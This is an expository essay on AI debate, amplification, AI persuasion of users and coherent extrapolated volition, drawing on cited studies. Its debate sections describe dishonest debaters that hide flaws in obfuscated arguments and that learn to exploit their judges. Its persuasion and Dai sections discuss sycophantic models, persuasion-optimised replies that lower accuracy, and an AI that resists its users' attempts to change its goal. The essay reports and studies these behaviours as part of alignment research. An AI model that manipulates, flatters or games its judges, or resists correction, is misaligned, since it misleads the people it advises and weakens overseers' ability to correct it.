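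An honest answer could be defined as one that would win a debate before a better-informed judge. This resembles Railton's ideal advisor, and researchers can partly test it by giving a judge more facts and more time and seeing whether her verdict changes. But somebody has to choose the facts and the order in which she learns them. The debaters also train with the actual judge, so if she and her better-informed self would disagree, they learn to satisfy the judge as she is.

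A stricter test would require an answer to survive every counterargument. Irving and colleagues' formula expresses this condition exactly, which makes it attractive as a definition, but it always produces a winner. When a debate has a fixed number of turns and the judge always picks a side, working backwards from the last turn shows that either Alice can force a "yes" or Bob can force a "no", whether or not there is any moral fact about trout. A clear verdict from perfect play is therefore no evidence that the question had a right answer. For example, if the minister always sides with whoever spoke last, the last speaker's answer survives every counterargument, and adding one more turn makes the opposite answer survive.

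An honest debater might also report that people really disagree. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between individuals and cultures to persist even after full reflection. Alice could say that the verdict on trout depends on whether a richer mental life makes pain worse, and that careful people differ about this. Others could check her claim by asking careful people. The 2018 proposal allows such answers, since judges are supposed to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Bob can challenge her by presenting a consideration that settles the matter. Irving and colleagues warn that the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can ever know anything. Developers would notice if debaters did this all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

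Reporting disagreement seems the safest standard for a system that advises the public, since the system then claims the least. But it is not enough for a value target, because the minister still has to decide what to do about the farms. If she waits for more deliberation, the farms will keep killing trout.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even when a question has a correct answer, an honest debater may not be able to defend it. Barnes and Christiano first dealt with simpler tricks by dishonest debaters, such as using a vague word early on and choosing its meaning later. To prevent this, they saved a copy of the debater at each statement so that the opponent could ask the copy what it had meant. In the trout debate, this would stop Bob from using "wrong" to mean "regrettable" in one turn and "worth banning" in the next.

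Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error, but neither side knows where the error is. He picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and that it supports his answer, then defends the claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

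Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that mathematicians know is a product of primes but can't factor. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. His opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to factor the number to say which. He can answer that her own proof must contain a mistake, though he can't say where either, so the two positions look alike to the judge.

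Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, twenty random checks will find it only 2% of the time. Rejecting long arguments would exclude many honest ones. In the physics debates, honest arguments had about thirty steps even with less than half the argument tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Small doubts about single steps compound across an argument, as small risks do along a chain of delegates.

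Moral arguments of this kind are easy to construct. One example is a chain of comparisons in which each harm is slightly milder than the one before but affects ten times as many animals, and is judged worse overall. Each step sounds reasonable, but after enough of them the chain implies that faint discomfort in an enormous number of trout is worse than torturing a person to death. Many people reject that conclusion but can't say which step is wrong.

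The honest debater is in a worse position here than in the large number example, where she can prove that a factor exists even though she can't find it. In the moral case, her only evidence of a flaw may be that the conclusion seems absurd, and moral reformers have sometimes been right when nearly everyone thought their views were absurd. Perhaps no step is wrong and the judge should accept the conclusion.

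### Giving probabilities to the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of Bob's error. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

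If Alice has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither of them knows which one it is, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob is off by only a tenth. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about a hundredth, so she can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep her reward for wrong answers close to zero with computing effort comparable to hers. But the bound on that effort includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten, so each step must have only a few subclaims.

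Bob can use the same strategy against a correct argument by being slightly pessimistic about every part of it. The protocol therefore protects honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, at every level the debate might reach, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 10.

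The value of $\rho$ matters because an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. With five levels, that is about one in 4,000 if $\rho$ is 4, and one in a million if $\rho$ is 10. Training would have to detect differences that small. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects Alice's case even when she is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by the first preprint's definition of stability.

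The reply applies to the factual parts of a moral question, such as how long trout stay conscious, as well as it does elsewhere, but the moral parts don't fit its assumptions. The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, a source that returns the correct answer whenever the protocol consults it, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still models the judge this way. If the minister's considered reactions constitute her values, she could be called such an oracle by definition, but only if her reactions stayed the same whatever the order and wording of the questions. People's moral reactions often change with order or wording.

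If the minister has a consistent bias, Alice can choose the subclaims where it helps her. Bob could respond by predicting the minister's biased answers and giving those as his estimates. But biased answers may contradict each other, and the protocol rewards Alice for finding inconsistencies in Bob's probabilities. Stability doesn't solve this, because it limits the damage only when each judgment is unlikely to be wrong. If a single prejudice shapes all of the minister's intuitions about fish, they may all be wrong.

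Rejecting unstable arguments is also less cautious in ethics than in engineering. A developer who rejects software because nobody can show that it works loses some time. In ethics, many arguments for reform depend on a single disputed principle, such as the claim that an animal's pain matters even if the animal has no idea of its future. A protocol that rejects such arguments would tend to favour existing practice.

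### Experiments on questions of fact

Most debate experiments use questions with known answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier results as mixed. Khan and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when debaters had no private text, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question without one. A debate on a moral question, such as one about trout, is usually closer to the second situation, since no hidden text contains the answer.

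*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream views on it and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In 448 sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In another 448 sessions, the judge heard from a single AI consultant that was right half the time.

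| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points and not statistically significant for sceptical judges. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% of them were still right at the end.

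Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 people in all, on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects such as mirror life. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant produced no improvement. This is good evidence that debate can move people away from false beliefs, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

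To test whether correcting one belief also corrects related ones, some participants read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but after statistical correction the result did not show a real effect ($p = 1.0$). This matters for values because reflective equilibrium requires people to carry a change in one judgment over to others. For example, a minister who changes her mind about trout would also have to revisit her views on other fish.

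Language models were less dependable judges than people. In one condition, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. This matters for any plan to use AI judges because human ones are slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues had found more encouraging results with AI judges given human-like personas, which reached 78.5% accuracy on the COVID-19 claims, well above the human judges.

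Researchers have also begun to train models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge decides only whether one debater's original answer to a maths problem is correct, and is told to ignore persuasive language. Carro and colleagues credit this research with the first evidence that debate makes a model less likely to exploit its judge's errors than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings does. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge. A judge of moral debates would find it hard to ignore persuasive language, because a vivid description of a trout suffocating, for example, is persuasive but may also be the most relevant point in the debate.

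### Experiments on moral questions

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from discussions in which several models exchange views and then vote. Researchers call both "debate", but in the second kind the models have only each other to convince. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied discussions without a judge. They took 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had up to four rounds to agree on a verdict.

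The outcome depended on whether the models answered at the same time or in turn. When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 66% of cases, and GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of all cases, compared with 28.2% for Claude. When they answered in turn, GPT-4.1 was the most likely to conform. Nearly 90% of discussions ended in agreement in the first round when Claude went first, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

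The models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, and the other two more often to empathetic dialogue. In discussions that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values the models cited rose by 30 to 60%. Speaking order had a large effect on whether the models agreed, though it has nothing to do with who was at fault. Someone who read only the end of such a discussion would not see this effect, and might take the agreement on both verdict and reasons for the result of reflection. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and used models that have since been replaced, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

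*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing than a single model to approve of breaking a moral norm to get a better overall result. This happened with all six models tested. Human groups show a similar shift, though apparently for different reasons in most cases. The experiment doesn't show whether the groups had reasoned better or had talked one another out of a sound reluctance to break the norm.

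*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) is closer to the 2018 game. Its debaters argued about subjective questions before a judge, another language model, whose prior beliefs significantly affected its verdicts. The finding in the title is good news for factual questions, where a model's beliefs are often correct. On a moral question, it suggests that the winning side may be the one the debaters' training happened to favour. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model that gives fish little weight, whichever of them argues for the trout starts at a disadvantage. The experimenters call their method of measuring the models' beliefs relatively weak, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

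None of these studies put AI debaters before human judges on a moral question. Irving and Askell suggest a way to do this when only some of the right answers are known. In one experiment, employers responded differently to otherwise identical applications depending on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could test whether a few steps of debate reduce the difference. They could also ask some judges a moral question about trout and others the same question about an uglier fish with the same capacity for pain. If debate brought the two verdicts closer, that would be evidence that it corrects at least one kind of moral error. The test depends on people already agreeing that a fish's looks are irrelevant, and it couldn't show whether the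 verdict on either fish was right.

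## How AI assistance can change the values of the people it consults

Amplification and debate both use a person's judgment as the standard, and outside the idealized versions, that person's values can change during the process. A minister who spends a year judging debates about trout, for example, will probably finish with different moral views from the ones she started with. Asking a chatbot for moral advice, or discussing politics through an AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine, can also change people's views. If the AI changes how someone judges, the change may be the reflection its designers hoped for. It may also damage the person's judgment, which the procedure will then keep using as its standard.

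Wei Dai argued in 2018 that researchers too readily assumed the human part of the system is safe. Machine learning systems often work well on inputs that resemble their training data and fail badly on others. Dai saw no reason to think human value judgments are different, since evolution and upbringing fitted them to a narrow range of situations. He called the resulting dangers human safety problems.

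In one of his examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is all right to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps if they never intend to resume it, and whether it matters if a second copy with identical creatures is running on the same machine. Most people have no trustworthy intuition about this. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

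An AI could push people into such situations while trying to help them. Dai's examples include giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, and inventing pleasures they can't resist, which would be addictive in the way video games are, but more strongly. An AI asked for moral arguments could also give the user ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong. The AI is intent-aligned in all these cases, but it makes people worse at forming the intentions it follows.

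A commenter asked how someone's values could be mistaken by their own standards. If the minister's values rank two alien situations, there seems to be nothing else to check the ranking against. Dai admitted he had no definitive answer, but he thought that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, which break down when a situation is too strange. He thought a value produced by such a breakdown is closer to one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain than to one learned in childhood. This is plausible for a quick judgment about copied creatures, but less clear for someone who has thought about them for years, because her new values may be as well supported as her old ones.

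### What a search for approval finds

Suppose an AI looks for a fish policy that the minister will approve. For each proposal, write

$A = V + E$,

where $V$ is how good she would find it on a fuller view, $E$ is the error in her judgment today, and $A$ is the approval she gives it today. The AI can observe only $A$. Let $V$ have a standard deviation of 1 across proposals. For familiar proposals, such as a new rule on stunning, let $E$ also have a standard deviation of 1. For strange ones, such as engineering fish that enjoy being caught, let it be 3. If values and errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the most popular of 1,000 proposals of each kind will on average look like this:

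| Kind of proposal | Approval today | Value on a fuller view |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Strange | 10.2 | 1.0 |

The AI recommends the engineered fish by a wide margin, although on reflection the minister would value them less than half as much as the stunning rule. The numbers are invented, but any search that selects proposals only by her approval will favour areas where her judgment is least reliable. If huge errors are more common than a bell curve implies, searching harder can eventually make the selected proposals no better than one picked at random. This can happen with just one honest assistant and one user, without the chain of corrupted copies that threatens an amplification tree.

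An adviser can also raise $A$ by changing the minister through conversation. The chain of delegates is meant to remove the incentive to do this by separating the judge from the world she judges, but an adviser who talks to its own judge every day is not separated from her.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a small search of this kind on real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the listener's opinion most. With open-source models, this method made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The method made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive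 as one version of the far larger GPT-4o.

The selection rule did not reward falsehood. Telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims may have been a by-product of whatever did persuade people. The effect on accuracy was small, but the search was also limited. On models that companies had already tuned heavily, the method increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points.

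Companies can create a similar pressure by training chatbots on users' ratings. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. Developers who used those ratings to choose a moral adviser would therefore have chosen the sycophantic model.

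### How far a conversation moves people

In the 2025 experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and said how far they agreed with a position. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved opinion less than the basic instruction did. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point, though *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites another experiment in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

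A reflecting person is supposed to want facts, but when the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

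Ministers have always had human advisers, who can be persuasive too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, most of them eligible for cash prizes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI, and were not told which. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

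| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Forty-three of them came back for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

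The AI's lead in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Slowing the AI down may therefore be a simple precaution for a reflection procedure, although the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the listener's feeling of having learned a lot. So if the minister feels much better informed after a conversation about trout, that feeling is weak evidence that she is.

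Most of the effect fades with time, and in the 2025 experiments about two-fifths of it remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation is therefore unlikely to remake anyone's values.

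It is less reassuring for training, because developers who collect a person's verdict right after a debate record a shift like the 12.9, and the model they train keeps it after she has returned to her old view. What people do while persuaded can also have effects that outlast the persuasion. In a separate experiment, an AI persuaded people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did. Some months later it had no remaining effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first.

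These experiments concerned policies and donations, and someone can change her mind about a policy because she has learned a fact, without changing her values. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, unlike a minister who consults the same AI every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or compound them.

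### Advice about right and wrong

In an early experiment on moral judgment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023) found that ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Readers shifted their judgments towards whichever answer they saw, even when they knew a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it influenced them.

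That chatbot is long obsolete, but people seem to respond to AI advice similarly in newer work. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish being convinced by an AI's reasons, which can help a person grow morally, from merely deferring to it, which can prevent or even reverse that growth. Their participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found AI advice on everyday dilemmas equally persuasive. In another of their studies, the AI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

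The participants apparently noticed nonsense but didn't weigh arguments. This is a problem for procedures that use a person's verdict as evidence about her values. If she defers to the AI, her verdict is just the AI's opinion, and training the AI on it reinforces that opinion.

Distrusting AI advice doesn't protect people much from its influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in twelve countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. They still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, particularly when it appealed to duties and rules rather than overall consequences. But in Liu and Moore's experiments, reported in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, people's trust in the AI and their willingness to act on its recommendations depended partly on how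 well its verdict fitted their existing beliefs. When users judge advice this way, their values are harder to change, for better or worse.

Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models consistently favour inaction in moral dilemmas and answer "no" more often than "yes". A model might therefore answer "no" both to a minister who asks "May we farm trout?" and to one who asks "Should we stop farming trout?", which would give them opposite advice.

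*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarizes the view of some scholars that AI should help people examine their assumptions and reason independently, and should not act as a moral authority. An AI used this way gives no verdict for people to defer to. But whoever chooses its questions still has influence. A minister who hears twenty questions about suffocation and one about the price of food will probably end up thinking about suffocation.

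### What people can do to protect their judgment

Rohin Shah thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly and often know what they don't know, so they should be able to notice when a situation is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has also worked far outside the environment in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that a person's intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants. Dai cited Nazism and cults as examples of human persuaders getting past this defence, and doubted it would hold against a more powerful search for ways around it. The listeners' failure to tell true claims from false ones supports his view, at least over fifteen minutes.

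The commenter cousin_it thought Dai had the danger backwards, because reflection leads people astray and instinct is the safety check. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while the theorist feels instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. History gives this view a good deal of support. Dai replied that instinct is reliable only near the conditions that formed it, and that it is no useful guide to creatures in a computer game. He later suggested using reflection and instinct to check each other. The minister would then distrust an argument that ends in something she finds monstrous, and also distrust her horror if she can't say what it is about. This doesn't tell her which to follow if the two still conflict.

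People might also choose the conditions in which they reflect. Dai proposed giving an AI a goal that refers to the settled views of idealized humans, such as simulated people in a safe and familiar environment with good company. Because nobody could compute those views at first, the AI would start by learning from real people. If those people later became corrupted, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the idealized views itself.

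Shah objected that sheltered people may know too little. He cited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who defended waterboarding, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Dai and Christiano answered that idealized people could also choose such an experience when they were ready for it, and Shah accepted the point.

Dai acknowledged that the proposal has a drawback. An AI that expects its users to become corrupted should resist their attempts to change its ultimate goal, but Christiano's case for amplification relies heavily on people being able to correct a system that has made a mistake. If the idealization contained an error, Dai's AI would treat the people who noticed it as corrupted.

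### Deliberation while others compete

A more modest hope is that AI systems could give people time to think. In Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), deliberation means working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition means activities like making money, campaigning and fighting wars, which reward whatever wins. Two people, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking, but that would mean halting economic development as well as war. Christiano would prefer them to hand the competition to AI systems that earn money and keep them safe. They could then think at a comfortable pace and later tell their AI systems how to use the gains.

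He imagines this as a slow and quite ordinary life, where people talk, raise children and change themselves cautiously. The idea answers Dai's worry that people will get power faster than they can handle it, since the AI would hold the power in the meantime. It assumes intent alignment, because an AI that also competes against its owner would not protect them.

Persuasion doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division. Alice needs to hear from Bob, because he knows things she doesn't and because other people help keep her sane. But Bob could also use any message to manipulate her. For example, if the minister's country has a neighbour that exports trout, that neighbour has an incentive to have its AI join her deliberations. Christiano said he wasn't sure there was any clean solution. Alice and Bob could think separately for a long time, but one of them might come back hostile. They could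 agree early on not to manipulate each other, but that agreement would be hard to enforce.

Dai thought that attackers would have the advantage. An AI that wants to change the minister's values can check whether she has accepted the new ones, so it can learn from every attempt. An AI that defends her has no such measure, because nobody knows a general way to separate manipulation from useful information. It could flag any message that seems out of character for the colleague who sent it, but then it might also block a colleague who had honestly changed his mind. Cutting off all her contact with other people would stop her moral development.

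The contest also favours people with simple values. Someone certain that only his god's glory matters can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, and lose nothing by his own standards. The minister thinks she may be wrong about fish, so she has to keep listening. A fast contest can also leave too little time to bargain. Alice and Bob might agree to treat each other decently while neither knows who will end up stronger, but if they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one may win before they agree.

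Christiano also worried about what would happen if AI assistance succeeded. A community with absurd beliefs would normally lose influence to better-informed rivals, but if AI systems protect its resources regardless, it can devote them to something nobody really likes. The discussion of the post distinguishes a mild version of this worry, in which a few groups go wrong and lose out to competitors, from a severe one, in which nearly everyone would go wrong without competition. Christiano told Dai that he saw little empirical support for widespread, permanent backsliding. There is also little evidence against it, since no society has yet deliberated for long without competitors.

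### Separating persuasion from help

If nobody can recognize manipulation by reading a message, it may still be possible to test the change the message produced. Suppose the minister talks to an AI and now gives a trout's pain twice the weight she did before. A reasonable test would have three steps:

1. Show her how the change came about, including what the developers rewarded the AI for, how many replies it considered and rejected, and which of its claims were false.
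2. Let an equally capable AI present the best opposing case, with as much time as the first one had.
3. Wait several weeks, then ask for her view again and have her explain it in her own words.

If she still endorses the new weight, the AI probably helped her. Waiting lets the temporary effect wear off, and asking her to explain her view herself makes it harder to present deference as conviction.

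With many participants, researchers could randomly assign the first AI to argue for more weight or for less, and leave a control group alone. Immediately afterwards, the views of the two persuaded groups will probably have diverged. If they still differ after all three steps, they depend on what the first AI argued. If both groups return to the control group's view, they may simply have forgotten the arguments. It would be encouraging if both groups reached the same new view, different from the control group's, because the first AI's position would then no longer explain their view.

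Telling a person that advice came from an AI can also distort her answer. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people preferred advice from the language model GPT-4 in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source, but in only 47% when they did, even though they had already seen evidence of its quality. A person might therefore drop a sound view of trout because she learned that it came from an AI. The opposing AI could also win by being better at persuasion, so both AIs should probably write at human speed.

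The test is weakest when a change alters the person's standards. The viewer of the paperclip advertisement would be grateful after reading a full account of how it changed her, if anyone could write one. Comparing her with a control group would show that she had changed, but only if the control group hadn't seen the advertisement too.

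## How amplified reflection differs from coherent extrapolated volition

Amplification and debate depend on a person's answers to questions. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed, an AI would instead predict what everyone alive would want if they were wiser and better informed, without having to ask them, and would act only where the predicted wishes agree.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his "volition". To work out Fred's volition, the AI needs only one fact that Fred lacks, which is where the diamond is.

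In other cases, facts are not enough, and the AI has to imagine the person with a different character, though one the person already wanted to have. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that could model Fred's mind would find that the plan would horrify him if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

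The AI also has to predict how people would influence one another, because someone who made every decision in isolation would become a different person. It then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement between many people's volitions without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

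### Spread, muddle and distance

Some of these predictions deserve more trust than others. The 2004 paper uses three rough measures of this, which Yudkowsky expected to replace with better ones:

- Spread is how unpredictable someone's volition is. An AI might be able to say only that she has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how far her volition contradicts itself. She might refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't.
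- Distance is how hard it would be to explain her volition to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would first need a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, and they should weaken the case for bringing something about faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will prize cheesecake for a reason nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, it should keep their options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, it should stop safely instead of guessing.

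Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days of writing it. He decided that CEV should be only a starting procedure for working out what people would like to replace it with. A built-in rule of compromise could get in the way, because people might have to compromise over whether to drop the rule. He now thought the rules about "yes" and "no" belonged to a world people might choose to live in, and might be unnecessary in the starting procedure.

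In his later account on Arbital, he recommends CEV for a project's second AI, after a first one has removed the immediate danger by carrying out a limited task. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, an AI running CEV should prevent the former and leave the toppings alone. If it finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of volition.

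### The procedures side by side

| | CEV | HCH | Delegation chain | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose values are the input? | Everyone alive | One person | One person, then the delegates chosen in turn | The judge or judges |
| Is the person changed or only helped? | Changed, in ways she would wish | Helped by copies of herself | Changed by living longer | Helped by arguments, though judging may change her |
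| Who does the extrapolating? | An AI predicts the result | The copies, or a model that imitates them | Future people, whose choices an AI predicts | Two AI systems argue and the judge decides |
| How do several people combine? | By agreement, weighted by strength and clarity | No rule | No rule | By whatever voting rule the developers choose |
| When does it stop? | When wishes agree or predictions get too uncertain | At a chosen depth | After a chosen number of links | After a fixed number of turns |
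| What if nobody agrees? | The AI leaves the matter open, or shuts down if nothing coheres | Each person gets her own answer | Each chain reaches its own end | The judge still picks a winner |
| What can developers do now? | Ask a model to guess | Run small trees | Very little, until AI systems reliably report what they know | Train debaters and test judges |

HCH needs a person who can read and answer questions, so nobody could run it on a baby. CEV extrapolates the volitions of babies but not those of animals. Arbital argues that extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences, and that human volitions will protect animals anyway if people would come to care about them. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, so even a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it. Animals therefore depend on human sympathy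 under both procedures, but HCH protects them only if H cares about them, while a minority's sympathy might be enough under CEV.

The two procedures also treat a person's faults differently. If Fred asks HCH whether to kill Steve, every copy he consults hates Steve too. One of them might examine Fred's motives and notice the hatred, but the definition doesn't ensure this. CEV removes the hatred because Fred wants to be rid of it. By the same logic, a Fred who wished he were more ruthless would become more ruthless. Yudkowsky guessed that most people wish to be kinder, but called his own reasoning for this worthless.

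The discussion of *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, raises a related problem. Agreement becomes harder the further an AI extrapolates, because people's ideas of who they would like to be come from abstract thinking, which differs widely between people. One commenter suggests combining people's present wishes first and extrapolating only the result. That would make agreement easier to find, but the combination would include uncorrected wishes like Fred's plan.

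The rule for combining wishes can also go badly wrong. One option in Arbital's account is to have representatives of different views bargain, on the understanding that if they fail, one person picked at random will rule the world. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Count hell as −100, a good future as +1 and an empty one as 0. Even if every other possible ruler would create a good future, the expected value of failed talks for the other 99% is

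$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$.

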